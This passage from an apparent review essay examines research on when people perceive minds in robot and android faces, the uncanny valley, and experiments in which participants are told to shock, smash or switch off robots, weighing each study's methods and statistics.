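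However, no group received neutral results, so a promise of friendship may have raised the threshold, rather than a prediction of loneliness lowering it. The researchers also had to exclude five students who never reached a usable threshold. These students were presumably among the most reluctant to see life in the faces, so the comparison would be distorted if one group lost more of them than the other.

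A face's sex and expression also matter. Using new blends of doll and human faces, Bowling and Banissy (2017), in *Emotion expression modulates perception of animacy from faces*, found that people needed less human likeness to see life in happy faces than in neutral ones, and less in men's faces than in women's. They found both results again with different participants and computer-generated faces in place of dolls. The difference between men's and women's faces might reflect a habit of treating women as objects. But women's faces also tend to have narrower jaws and lighter skin, as dolls do, so they may look more like the dolls to begin with.

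Bowling and Banissy note that earlier studies put the even-odds point anywhere from 56 to 68 per cent human. All of these estimates are on the human side of the midpoint, so the general finding is fairly secure, but there is no single percentage at which people start to see a mind in a face. Individuals differ far more than groups do. In Powers and colleagues' first study, one student consistently saw life at 53 per cent human and another only at 99.8 per cent, so the same android could look alive to one and like a doll to the other.

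A group bias of a few percentage points also affects only faces near the boundary. An ordinary photograph of a person is 100 per cent human, well above the average threshold for either group. The experiments therefore don't explain how people come to deny the minds of humans whose faces they can see. They are more relevant to robots, since a manufacturer could make a face just above or just below the threshold.

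### Two explanations of eeriness

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner used three experiments to test their idea that a machine with experience, or a human without it, unnerves people.

The first experiment used Kaspar, a University of Hertfordshire robot with a humanlike face. About 120 people watched a twelve-second video that showed either its face or the wiring visible from behind. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving (1.77 against 1.32) and attributed more experience to it (1.71 against 1.30), but not more agency. The ratings of experience statistically accounted for part of the difference in unease. But all these scores are close to the bottom of the scale, so the humanlike view produced only slight unease and almost no belief that Kaspar could feel.

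The other experiments used written descriptions to vary the mind a being was said to have without changing its looks. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer that was merely powerful, could plan and control itself, or could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Another 44 saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, could not plan or set goals, or could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The table gives their average unease on the same five-point scale.

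| Description | Supercomputer | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.22 | 1.88 |
| Agency added to the computer or removed from the man | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| Experience added to the computer or removed from the man | 3.27 | 2.88 |

Changing experience made a large difference in both cases, while changing agency made almost none. The man who cannot feel is the closest thing in these experiments to a philosophical zombie. People found him more unnerving than a normal man, but nobody asked them whether hurting him would be acceptable.

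*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (2026) gives a reason for the difference between agency and experience: people build machines to compute and plan, so an agent-like machine still fits their idea of a machine, while a feeling one does not. This explanation fits the supercomputer well. It applies less clearly to eerie faces, because reading that a computer feels fear is very different from looking at an android. A computer with emotions might also worry people because of what it could do next.

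Wang and colleagues tested the rival explanation that viewers first see an android as alive and then change their minds. They showed 58 students 57 faces of humans, androids and mechanical-looking robots. The students rated how alive each face looked on a scale from 1 to 6, first after seeing it for a tenth of a second, then in later rounds after half a second and a full second.

| Time on screen | Human faces | Android faces | Mechanical faces |
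|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5.07 | 3.14 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.90 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| 1 second | 4.93 | 2.37 | 1.08 |

Only the androids came to look significantly less alive, and nearly all of the drop came within the first half-second. The ratings should have risen if people start by seeing a lifeless object and gradually find a mind in it, but Gray and Wegner did not commit themselves to that order. Even after a full second, the androids looked more alive than the mechanical robots, so someone could lose most of their first impression of life in an android and still be disturbed by what remains.

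Another problem is that the students always saw the shortest exposures first and the same faces again in each later round. They may have rated the androids lower because they had learned to recognise them, not because they had longer to look.

Wang and colleagues then tried to stop the androids from seeming less alive with longer viewing. After the first tenth of a second, they filtered the faces to leave only fine detail for one group of 22 students and only coarse shapes for another 22. This decline no longer appeared, and the androids also seemed less uncanny. In the fine-detail group, for example, uncanniness fell from 4.39 to 3.99 on a six-point scale.

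The starting scores cast doubt on this evidence that a loss of apparent life causes the eeriness. In the fine-detail group, the androids scored 3.46 for life after a tenth of a second in the ordinary rounds but only 2.69 in the filtered rounds, even though the filter had not yet been applied. The students had probably learned from the ordinary rounds which faces were androids, so the scores had little room to fall, with or without a filter.

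The direction of cause is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues think an android is eerie because people have stopped attributing a mind to it. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, however, cites research in which people denied that a robot had a mind in order to feel less disturbed by it. If this is right, the eeriness may sometimes come first.

Eeriness may not depend on seeing a mind. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested the predictions of nine theories with 136 participants and found support for one based on configural processing, the way people take in the arrangement of a face's features as a whole. People are so practised at this that a small error in the spacing of the eyes can immediately look wrong. Gray and Wegner themselves mention that monkeys also react badly to near-realistic faces, which suggests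 the feeling does not always require thoughts about minds.

The perceptual theory has the mildest consequences for moral protection. A viewer who recoils from an android's badly spaced eyes has learned nothing about whether it can suffer, and has no more reason to hurt an eerie android than an attractive one. Under Wang and colleagues' theory, however, the viewer loses a reason for restraint within half a second, so almost any real encounter with an android would take place after that reason is gone.

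### Whether seeing a mind changes how people act

The participants in these experiments only rated pictures, and their ratings had no consequences for the faces. To test whether the boundary is related to moral inhibition, researchers would have to make people choose between the welfare of a blended face and something they wanted, such as money. Based on the existing ratings, the amount people give up should rise steeply around two-thirds human if they protect whatever seems to have a mind, or steadily from the doll to the person if they protect whatever they find pleasant.

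People in Gray and colleagues' survey were more reluctant to harm beings they saw as more able to feel, which gives some reason to expect the steep rise. But *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* objects that this is only a correlation, and that it is unclear what "harming" something means when it can't feel pain. Its questions were therefore about specific acts, such as throwing a robot away.

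As the paper's title suggests, how people treat something can also affect how they perceive it. When people think of someone doing good or harm, they tend to imagine a recipient who can feel it. Helping a robot may therefore lead a person to see a mind in it, so a link between kindness and perceived minds doesn't prove that the perception came first.

A face is only one source of information about a mind. Viewers of the blends had only the face to judge by, whereas the owner of an android knows where it came from. In Dick's novel, Luba Luft's face would be at the human end of any of these scales, but the hunters still kill her once they know that she is an android. Someone who sees life in a robot's face may hesitate before switching it off, or may dismiss the impression as a product of the robot's design.

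## Experiments in which people are told to hurt, smash or switch off a robot

In Terrel Miedaner's story "The Soul of the Mark III Beast", part of his 1977 novel *The Soul of Anna Klane*, a man named Hunt gives a woman named Dirksen a hammer and invites her to destroy a small machine shaped like a beetle. She damages it, and red lubricating fluid spreads across the table. As she raises the hammer to finish destroying it, the machine begins to whimper like a baby. She drops the hammer and tells Hunt to turn the machine off. Her blow has jammed the switch, so Hunt smashes the machine himself.

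The beetle looks no more human when Dirksen stops than when she started, and only its behaviour has changed. Researchers have put volunteers in much the same position by telling them to give a robot electric shocks, smash it or switch it off. They measure moral inhibition by counting the people who refuse and timing how long the others hesitate. These measures record what people do, unlike the ratings of blended faces.

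### Electric shocks

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants at Yale University to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, and to make each shock stronger than the last. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but protested as if he did. In one version, 65 per cent of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In the "Proximity" version, with the learner in the same room, 40 per cent did.

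Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated the "Proximity" version of Milgram's obedience experiment with a simple Lego robot as the learner. The robot had a face that could show emotions and arms that shook more as the voltage rose. It complained that the shocks hurt, begged the participant to stop and refused to go on. The experimenter stayed in the room and urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue, up to three times. All 20 participants, students or employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven, went to 450 volts. They showed compassion for the robot, but those who wanted to stop continued when urged.

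Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, which they saw as a limit on the "media equation", the theory that people treat computers and other media much as they treat other people. The conclusion is very likely true, but the gap between 100 and 40 per cent is less reliable than it looks. The Eindhoven experiment had no comparison group told to shock a human, so the comparison is with Americans from four decades earlier. Participants were also told that the robot's new learning algorithm was sensitive to electricity, so some may have thought of the shocks as part of its training. And 20 people are too few to show that nobody would refuse. If one person in seven would refuse, a group of 20 would still contain no refusers about 5 per cent of the time.

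*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) replaced the learner with a life-sized virtual woman. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three saw and heard her become distressed, say that she had never agreed to this and ask to stop. At the nineteenth of the twenty shocks, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other eleven met her for only a few seconds and then read her answers as text, with no protests.

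All eleven people in the text group gave every shock, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see her. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the eleven in the text group. Among those who could see her, the average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end. In the text group it rose at first and then fell back almost to its resting level. Two people who could see her stressed the correct answers as they read out the options, because they wanted to help her.

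Participants were inhibited even though they were certain that nobody could be hurt. It is harder to tell which feature of the woman inhibited them, because those who saw her face also heard her voice and her protests. Three of the six who stopped early gave nineteen shocks, continuing through all her protests and stopping only once she had gone limp. Some participants may also have recognised the situation, since five of the twelve who wanted to stop knew Milgram's experiment well, although Slater and colleagues found no significant effect of this knowledge.

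### Smashing

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, suspected that the people who shocked the Lego robot might have gone further if the experiment had let them. They therefore told 25 design students to use a hammer to kill a Crawling Microbug, a cheap insect-like robot kit that moves towards light. Each student first spent three minutes guiding the robot with a flashlight. It followed the light easily for 14 students. For the other 11, the researchers had turned down one of its two light sensors, so it veered to one side and seemed stupid.

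A computer then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, whichever version the student had played with. The experimenter handed over the hammer and told the student to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its "genes". All the students did so. Those who had the stupid version hit it about three times as often as those who had the clever one, which might mean that people are less willing to hit a robot that seems intelligent.

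The number of blows is a poor measure of restraint, however. The students had to continue until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so someone who tapped it timidly would need more blows than someone who swung hard. Bartneck and Hu point out that a single heavy blow could be meant to spare the robot any suffering. The number of blows did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into, and the overall damage was similar for the clever and stupid robots. The researchers had also planned to time how long the students hesitated, but a camera fault lost the sound for two-thirds of them.

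The students' comments suggest some discomfort. One called the robot innocent, and another wrote, "This is inhumane!" Almost everyone in the usable videos giggled or laughed while hammering. Bartneck and Hu compare this with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants, who felt trapped between the experimenter and the victim. But the students may also have laughed because the idea of killing a toy for its genes seemed funny.

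Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, timed people's hesitation before striking a robot. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small robotic toy that resembles an insect, and then to hit it with a mallet. The toy moved for some participants and stayed still for others. Some participants first read a story about it. In one story, the toy was called Frank, liked to play and had a favourite colour. The other story described an unnamed "object" that had escaped from the building and behaved oddly ever since.

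People hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average without a story, 5.4 seconds with the story about Frank and 6.1 seconds with the story about the object. The difference between each story and no story only just reached statistical significance, on a one-sided test for longer hesitation. The evidence was stronger among people who saw the toy stay still, who hesitated for 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 seconds without one.

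Movement made no significant difference overall, even though people often take movement as a sign of life and Mori expected it to strengthen reactions to robots. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked insects and were keener to hit a toy that scuttled. They also suggest that the toy's simple movements fell short of what the stories had led people to expect.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about empathic concern, the general tendency to feel compassion for others. Those who scored high hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for those who scored low. When the toy stayed still, people with more empathic concern tended to hesitate longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). Darling said in an interview that the name Frank and his backstory "had a huge effect on the high-empathy people" (Lalji, 2015,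 *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*).

That is probably too strong, since 0.37 is a moderate correlation. The name may not have mattered either, because people hesitated about as long when the story called the toy an object. Participants also answered the questionnaire after striking the toy, and someone who had just hesitated over Frank might describe themselves as more compassionate. Even so, the hesitation is hard to explain by the toy's looks, since its plastic body was the same in every group and people were slower to hit it after reading a few sentences about it.

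Refusals were not much more common with a much more humanlike robot. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, used Pepper, a robot 120 centimetres tall with large eyes, arms and a childlike voice. Participants in Glasgow, aged 18 to 83, spent about ten minutes with it. They drew it, watched it pretend to play the saxophone and told it what to add to a shopping list. The experimenter then gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet and asked them to hit Pepper hard on the head. She stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it. Only three of the 65 people in the analysis refused, and 44 got up without protest.

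### Switching off

Switching off a robot is milder than smashing it, because most machines can be switched on again. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) made switching off more serious by telling participants that it would erase the robot's memory and personality forever. The robot was an iCat, 38 centimetres tall, with a cat's face and moving eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. It sat beside each participant for eight minutes and suggested moves in Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden combination of colours. Half the versions gave good advice and half gave bad advice. Some asked politely before making a suggestion, while others insisted that it was their turn.

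The experimenter then told the participant by walkie-talkie from another room to switch the robot off. The robot immediately begged to stay on. The participant had to turn a dial to switch it off, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial turned. Nobody urged the participants any further, and they could have left the robot on, but all 38 people in the analysis switched it off. The table gives the average time they took in seconds.

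| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Bad advice | 17.7 | 11.8 |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the clever, agreeable robot as the stupid, disagreeable one. Those with the clever robot enjoyed the game less, so enjoyment does not explain the delay. Once people with the clever, agreeable robot began turning the dial, they took less than a second on average to turn it all the way. They spent the rest of the time deciding, listening to the robot or perhaps talking to it.

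Bartneck and colleagues infer that intelligence made the cat robot seem more alive. But they never asked participants how alive it seemed, so they had to assume that people hesitated longer because it seemed more alive. People could also have hesitated out of gratitude for good advice or reluctance to lose a useful partner. Only eight people had the clever, agreeable robot, and their times varied so widely (a standard deviation of 23 seconds) that a few slow individuals could account for much of the average. Because the robot begged in every version, we can't tell from the experiment whether begging made any difference.

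Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether a robot's begging discourages people from switching it off. Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, planned a week's activities and answered questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot was sociable with half of them, joking, for example, that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the other half, it only confirmed their answers and moved on. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies from a script.

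After about ten minutes, a voice over the loudspeakers said that the computer was saving the data and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 people, the robot then cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of them left it on. Of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent, only one left it on. The difference is 28 percentage points, though with groups this small the true difference is probably between about 13 and 42 points. Whether the robot had been sociable did not significantly affect how many people left it on.

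This is the clearest result among these experiments, because both groups saw the same robot but only one group heard it beg. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will (some gave more than one reason). Three said they had been free to choose, two hoped to continue the conversation, two were afraid of doing something wrong and one was surprised.

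Even so, 30 of the 43 people switched off a robot that had just said it was afraid. The plea affected hesitation mainly among people who were comfortable with robots or enthusiastic about technology, and had no clear effect on those with a strongly negative attitude to robots.

### Looks compared with behaviour

The table puts these machines beside Milgram's human learner.

| Being | Appearance | Did it plead? | Task | People who refused |
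|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's learner ("Proximity") | Human | Yes | Give shocks | 60% |
| Virtual woman, seen and heard | Life-sized human figure | Yes | Give shocks | 6 of 23 |
| Lego robot | Simple face and arms | Yes | Give shocks | None of 20 |
| Microbug | Insect | No | Smash it | None of 25 |
| Pepper | Child-sized humanoid | No | Hit it with a mallet | 3 of 65 |
| iCat | Cat's face | Yes | Switch it off | None of 38 |
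| Nao, silent | Small humanoid | No | Switch it off if they liked | 1 of 42 |
| Nao, begging | Small humanoid | Yes | Switch it off if they liked | 13 of 43 |

In several of these cases, a robot's behaviour seems to have affected people more than its looks did. Pepper and the silent Nao drew only slightly more refusals than the less human-looking Microbug. The begging Nao drew many more than the silent one, although the two looked identical. In the cat-robot experiment, changing the robot's advice and manners tripled people's hesitation, while its face stayed the same.

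But none of these experiments gave the same behaviour to robots with different bodies, so they cannot isolate the effect of looks. In the first three rows, all the learners pleaded, and more people refused the more human the learner looked, which suggests that looks may matter as well. The comparison is not fair, because Milgram's participants thought they were hurting a real man. Slater and colleagues also told theirs in advance that they could leave at any time, while the experimenter in Eindhoven urged participants to go on. Bartneck and Hu expected people to be more reluctant to destroy more humanlike robots, as they are more reluctant to kill a horse than a mouse. A proper test would give Nao's plea to a plain box, a toy dog and an android.

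Pleading does not always stop people from switching a robot off. The cat robot begged, and all 38 people switched it off even though they believed that this would destroy its personality. Switching Nao off would have done no permanent harm, yet 13 people left it on. The lower stakes can hardly explain why more people held back. The instructions are a more likely explanation, because they told participants with the cat robot that they would have to switch it off, but told those with Nao that they could if they wished. The wording of an instruction may therefore matter more than the harm it describes, though this is only a guess, since the experiments also used different robots and took place in different countries.

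In Cavell's story, a protest changes the narrator's attitude to the automaton. The Nao experiment gives this some support, although Nao's plea changed the behaviour of only a minority of people. The experiment does not show a threshold of human likeness, because each participant made only one decision about one robot.

### What hesitation measures

Refusal is easier to interpret than hesitation, which each group of researchers defined differently. In the cat-robot experiment, hesitation was the time from the instruction until the dial reached the off position, including the robot's begging. Horstmann and colleagues started timing only after Nao had finished its plea and stopped at the first push of the button. Darling and colleagues timed from the instruction to the blow, and Riddoch and Cross from the instruction until the person began to stand up. Comparing 34.5 seconds in one experiment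 with 6 seconds in another is therefore of little use for judging which robot people were more reluctant to harm.

The researchers also treated refusals differently. Darling and colleagues assigned anyone who refused to strike the toy a hesitation time one second longer than the longest one measured. Horstmann and colleagues left refusers out of their averages, which can hide the strongest reluctance. If ten people hear a robot beg, five refuse to switch it off and the other five each take 5 seconds, the average is 5 seconds, the same as if all ten had complied in 5 seconds. The experiment with Nao may have this problem, since it excluded 13 people who heard the plea and one who did not.

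Hesitation to hit a robot is hard to interpret because it can have many causes. Riddoch and Cross interviewed their participants about what they had been thinking before they stood up to hit the robot Pepper. Thirty of the 65 said they had needed time to take in the task, which followed a repetitive computer exercise. Twenty-five thought about how expensive the robot was. Eighteen were distracted by the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Thirteen worried that Pepper might react, for example by screaming or hitting back. Seven were working out how to do the most damage, and six wondered whether the request was a joke.

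The time people hesitate before hitting a robot is an unreliable measure of pity, because someone may also hesitate while planning the most destructive blow. Four people said that everything had happened so quickly that they followed the instruction without thinking, so their short hesitation does not show that they felt nothing for the robot.

Pity was also common in the interviews. Sixteen people felt some connection to Pepper, and nine of these mentioned their conversation about shopping, although the robot had asked only simple questions with fixed replies. Nine thought hitting it would be an abuse of power, like hitting a puppy or a child. Thirty-three spoke of it as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Some of them said they knew it was only a machine but felt upset anyway.

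Interviews can also mislead, because people do not always know why they hesitated and may invent a respectable reason afterwards. Someone embarrassed to have pitied a machine could say he was thinking about its price. Someone who has just agreed to hit a robot with childlike eyes might claim more pity than she felt.

### Obedience, property and surprise

Judging by the interviews, obedience best explains why so many people complied. Thirty-seven of the 65 participants said they had not wanted to hit Pepper but had thought it was an essential part of the experiment. Their behaviour alone would have made them look willing. The fact that everyone obeyed in the Lego robot and Microbug experiments is therefore weak evidence that people think they may do what they like to robots, especially since 40 per cent of Milgram's participants gave the maximum shock to a man they could see.

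Some participants stressed the right answers to help the virtual woman, and others pitied Pepper and planned to give it only a light tap. They had noticed the victim and were looking for a way to satisfy the experimenter without hurting it much. Their behaviour does not fit the traditional explanation of obedience, which Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) describe in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. In that account, people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they attend only to its demands and become insensitive to the victim.

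Concern for property is the most obvious alternative to sympathy as an explanation for people's reluctance to harm a robot. A clever or sophisticated robot looks expensive, and Bartneck and Hu acknowledge that people would hesitate longer before destroying a Fabergé egg than a chocolate one. In the interviews about Pepper, 30 people disliked destroying property in general and 19 called it wasteful or unnecessary. One said that smashing a toaster would bother him too, because engineers had worked hard to design it.

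All 25 people who mentioned cost agreed to hit the robot, so concern about cost did not make anyone refuse. It is also a poor explanation for some of the other results. Participants were given the Hexbug, a small toy, for taking part, and its price was the same with or without a story. Switching off Nao would not have damaged it, and the experimenter had told participants they could do it. A few people may have feared breaking it by pressing the wrong button, but that fear should have been about as common in the group whose robot stayed silent.

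Surprise can explain much of the hesitation over Nao. People who switched it off took the following average times in seconds.

| | Nao begged | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable robot | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Task-focused robot | 14.4 | 4.3 |

In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people hesitated longest to switch off a robot that had shown no feelings and then suddenly claimed to be afraid. The researchers had predicted the longest hesitation after a sociable conversation, because people would like the robot more. People did like the sociable robot more, and felt more stress afterwards, but they didn't hesitate as long. The researchers suggest that people had to reconcile the unsociable robot's plea with their earlier impression of it. Technology enthusiasts may also have waited to see what it would do next.

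Surprise is a less convincing explanation of the refusals. If surprise had caused them, clearly more people should have refused to switch off the task-focused robot than the sociable one, but there was no significant difference. The sample may have been too small to detect a moderate difference, though only one of the 14 people who left the robot on mentioned surprise as a reason.

Participants may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Three people in the experiment with Pepper thought of Milgram, and four wondered whether the task was a test of their morality. Someone who suspected this might refuse in order to pass. The participants with Nao did not know beforehand that they would have a chance to switch it off, but they knew that cameras were recording them, and a robot that suddenly begs could look like part of a test. They may also have been obeying the robot, since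 it had been giving them instructions for ten minutes and its plea could have seemed like another one.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying what Nao does just before participants can switch it off. Nao could say that it is afraid, warn that switching it off would damage an expensive part, calmly tell the participant to leave it on, or suddenly start singing. If only the expression of fear persuaded many people to leave Nao on, sympathy would be the best explanation. If the calm instruction worked equally well, the 13 people who spared Nao may have been obeying the robot, much as the 20 who shocked the Lego robot obeyed the experimenter.

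## Watching robots being abused: whether an eerie look lowers protection

People who hit a robot in a laboratory may do so only because an experimenter told them to. Someone who watches a video of a stranger kicking a robot isn't under that pressure, so their reaction may be a better guide to sympathy. Studies of onlookers can also test whether the uncanny valley extends to moral protection. If it does, people should feel less sympathy for an eerie, fairly humanlike robot than for a plainly mechanical one.

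### Three robots and their attackers

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one video, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. Software counted brief expressions of anger on participants' faces through their webcams. Afterwards, participants rated the robot's humanness and eeriness and their own anger and guilt. The table gives the averages.

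| | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Angry expressions per person | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The two-legged robot scored highest for eeriness and gave people the strongest spine-tingling feeling. Yet its viewers reported as much anger as the humanoid's viewers and more than the spider's, and their faces showed the most anger. Yang and colleagues conclude that eeriness does not reduce moral concern and may increase it. They suggest that viewers have to work harder to judge what they see when a robot is between machine and human, because neither the rules about animals nor those about people fit it.

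The first half of that conclusion is fairly safe for robots like these, because sympathy did not appear to fall as eeriness rose. The claim that eeriness heightens concern depends on the facial expressions, since self-reported anger did not peak at the two-legged robot. Participants averaged only 0.16 expressions each, or about 32 in total, so at least five in six showed none. The scores also varied so widely that a few viewers could have produced most of the expressions.

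The robots were also attacked in different ways. Pulling the legs off a machine can look like an engineering test, and one viewer assumed that the people were checking whether the robot adapted to shorter legs. Kicking something until it falls over looks like bullying. The spider's viewers may therefore have been less angry because of the type of attack rather than the robot's shape. Participants also rated eeriness after watching the attack, so the violence may have partly caused the eerie feeling.

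It is also doubtful that these robots form a valley. The two-legged robot was significantly more spine-tingling than the humanoid, but not significantly eerier. Viewers did not find the humanoid significantly more human than the two-legged robot, so it is unclear which ranks higher in human likeness. None of the robots looked nearly human, and Mori placed the valley just short of a healthy person. The study had no human victim for comparison. The paper also describes guilt as significantly higher for the humanoid than for the spider, but that difference met only a looser standard than usual (p < 0.10).

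Participants' anger rises from the spider to the two-legged robot and then levels off. This pattern is consistent with a threshold between the two, but three robots are far too few to establish one, particularly since each participant saw only one.

The participants' written answers are perhaps more informative. Many viewers of the spider treated the question as a matter of property. "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'," one wrote. Others pitied the spider but called their own pity irrational. Viewers of the two-legged robot compared it to a bullied child and condemned the people who kicked it, often because they thought anyone who mistreats a robot would probably mistreat people too. Viewers disagreed most about the humanoid. Some wanted robots to have legal protection from harm, but another wrote that a toaster that resembles a human is still a toaster. However,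 the paper's section on these answers describes the humanoid as four-legged and animal-like, which makes it hard to trust the finer distinctions between the two more humanlike robots.

### Moral outlook

If people's values affect how humanlike a robot must be before they care about it, the averages could hide large differences between people. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, tested this on what appear to be the same 201 people. A questionnaire measured how much each person valued care and fairness, and how much they valued loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers calculated a "progressivism" score by subtracting each person's average for loyalty, authority and purity from their average for care and fairness. Participants averaged 5.73 for care and fairness and 4.07 for the other values, a difference of 1.66. The researchers split them into high and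 low groups at the median progressivism score of 1.63.

Both groups reacted more strongly to the two humanlike robots than to the spider, and the effect of the robot's form did not differ significantly between the groups. Outlook affected how willing people were to be physically close to the robot, for example by standing next to it (5.97 in the high group and 5.46 in the low group).

It also affected the reasons people gave. Both groups mostly rejected special protection for the spider. Among viewers of the other two robots, those in the low group tended to judge the attackers' decency, and about 40 per cent of them supported some legal protection for robots. Those in the high group wrote angrier comments and more often said robots should have protection if they become sentient.

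Yang and colleagues infer that human likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to a robot, while their values shape how they reason about it. This separates the two roles too sharply. Dividing 201 people by three robots and two outlooks leaves about 33 in each group, enough to detect only a large difference in how people with each outlook respond to likeness. The split by outlook also puts people who score 1.62 and 1.64 in different groups, although their values are almost the same. And some people felt sorry for the spider, so likeness did not determine whether they cared.

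### Looks, feelings and abilities

Shin (2021), in *Uncanny Valley*, avoided mismatched attacks by using photographs in which nobody harms the robot. Sixty-two Korean students rated a mechanical robot, a humanoid and an android on scales from 1 to 7. Shin measured moral care with questions such as whether harming the robot would make the student uncomfortable.

| | Mechanical robot | Humanoid | Android |
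|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a human | 1.48 | 3.32 | 5.87 |
| Unease | 1.96 | 3.24 | 4.05 |
| Ability to feel | 1.61 | 2.94 | 3.55 |
| Moral care | 3.15 | 3.31 | 3.57 |

The android made students about twice as uneasy as the mechanical robot, but they cared about it no less. This is a better test of a valley in moral care than the videos of attacks, because the android looked much more like a person than the mechanical robot or the humanoid did. The result also counts against a threshold in looks, because similarity rose by more than four points while moral care rose by less than half a point, and the rise in moral care was not statistically significant.

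Shin suggests that the android's apparent mind may have raised moral care while its eeriness lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out. There is some evidence that apparent mind raised care, since students who thought the android more able to feel also cared more about harming it (a correlation of 0.45). There is very little evidence that eeriness lowered it, because unease was unrelated to moral care (0.01). Students who found the android eerier also tended to think it more able to feel, which could hide a negative effect of eeriness. But adjusting for this only changes the correlation to about −0.14, which is too weak to mean much with 62 students.

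In a second experiment, 107 students read about a robot instead. Some read about its practical functions, such as finding information quickly, while others read about a robot that gives people emotional support and has humanlike emotions such as anxiety. The emotional robot received more moral care (5.27 against 4.54) and caused no more unease. But among students who read about the emotional robot, those who felt more uneasy cared less about harming it (a correlation of −0.34).

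That correlation is the clearest sign in these studies that unease can go with less protection. The students were reacting to a description, though, so it does not show that an eerie look has this effect. People who dislike the idea of a machine with emotions may report more unease about such a machine and less concern for it.

Perceived mind does not always predict compassion, either. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, showed each of 160 people one of five online videos. Four featured a Boston Dynamics robot, either the dog-like Spot or the humanoid Atlas. The robot either demonstrated its abilities or tried to do a task while a person interfered, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

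People thought Spot was more conscious than Atlas when the robots were demonstrating their abilities. Spot's video showed it opening a door, and the researchers infer that a surprisingly humanlike ability suggests a mind more strongly than a humanlike body does. But when a person attacked the robots, viewers thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than Spot. They also judged the attack on Atlas more harshly, rating it 3.13 on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), compared with 3.91 for the attack on Spot. That difference in ratings was only just significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for participants' gender.

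People reported slightly more discomfort about robots after watching Spot's videos than after watching Atlas's (4.64 against 4.22 out of 9), and they felt less compassion for Spot when it was attacked. This seems to suggest that unease lowers protection, but it isn't evidence of a valley, since Spot looks much less human than Atlas. People were also rating their discomfort with robots in general, not with the one in the video.

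The results show that people's compassion can differ from their beliefs about consciousness. Küster and colleagues, who include David Gunkel, see this as support for his relational approach to moral status, but the results don't show that the compassion was right.

### The harm-made mind

Most of these findings rest on the assumption that viewers first perceive a mind in the robot and then respond to it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, found evidence for the opposite order. In four experiments, people attributed more of a mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state when someone had deliberately harmed them. In one of the stories, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, a nurse deliberately unplugs the patient's food supply. The robot story is about George, a social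 robot that can detect and show emotions. Its caretaker, Dr Richardson, either oils its circuits regularly or keeps stabbing its sensors with a scalpel because he envies its creator.

This happens because people understand a moral act as involving two parties, one who acts and one who feels the result. Stabbing George looks cruel, but a robot does not seem able to suffer. Readers therefore complete the pair by attributing pain to George, and then more of a mind in general. Psychologists call this dyadic completion.

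In dyadic completion, which Ward sums up as "morality creates minds", an act seems wrong, so the victim seems to feel pain. People normally reason from pain to wrongness, as when they think that kicking a dog is wrong because it can feel pain. If they instead reason from wrongness to pain, their impression that a beaten robot is suffering is poor evidence that it is, and the researchers themselves call that impression an intuitive error.

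Their fifth experiment found that people saw conscious victims as having less of a mind when someone harmed them, as research on dehumanization would predict. Cruelty may therefore narrow the apparent gap between robots and humans by making robots seem to feel more and humans less.

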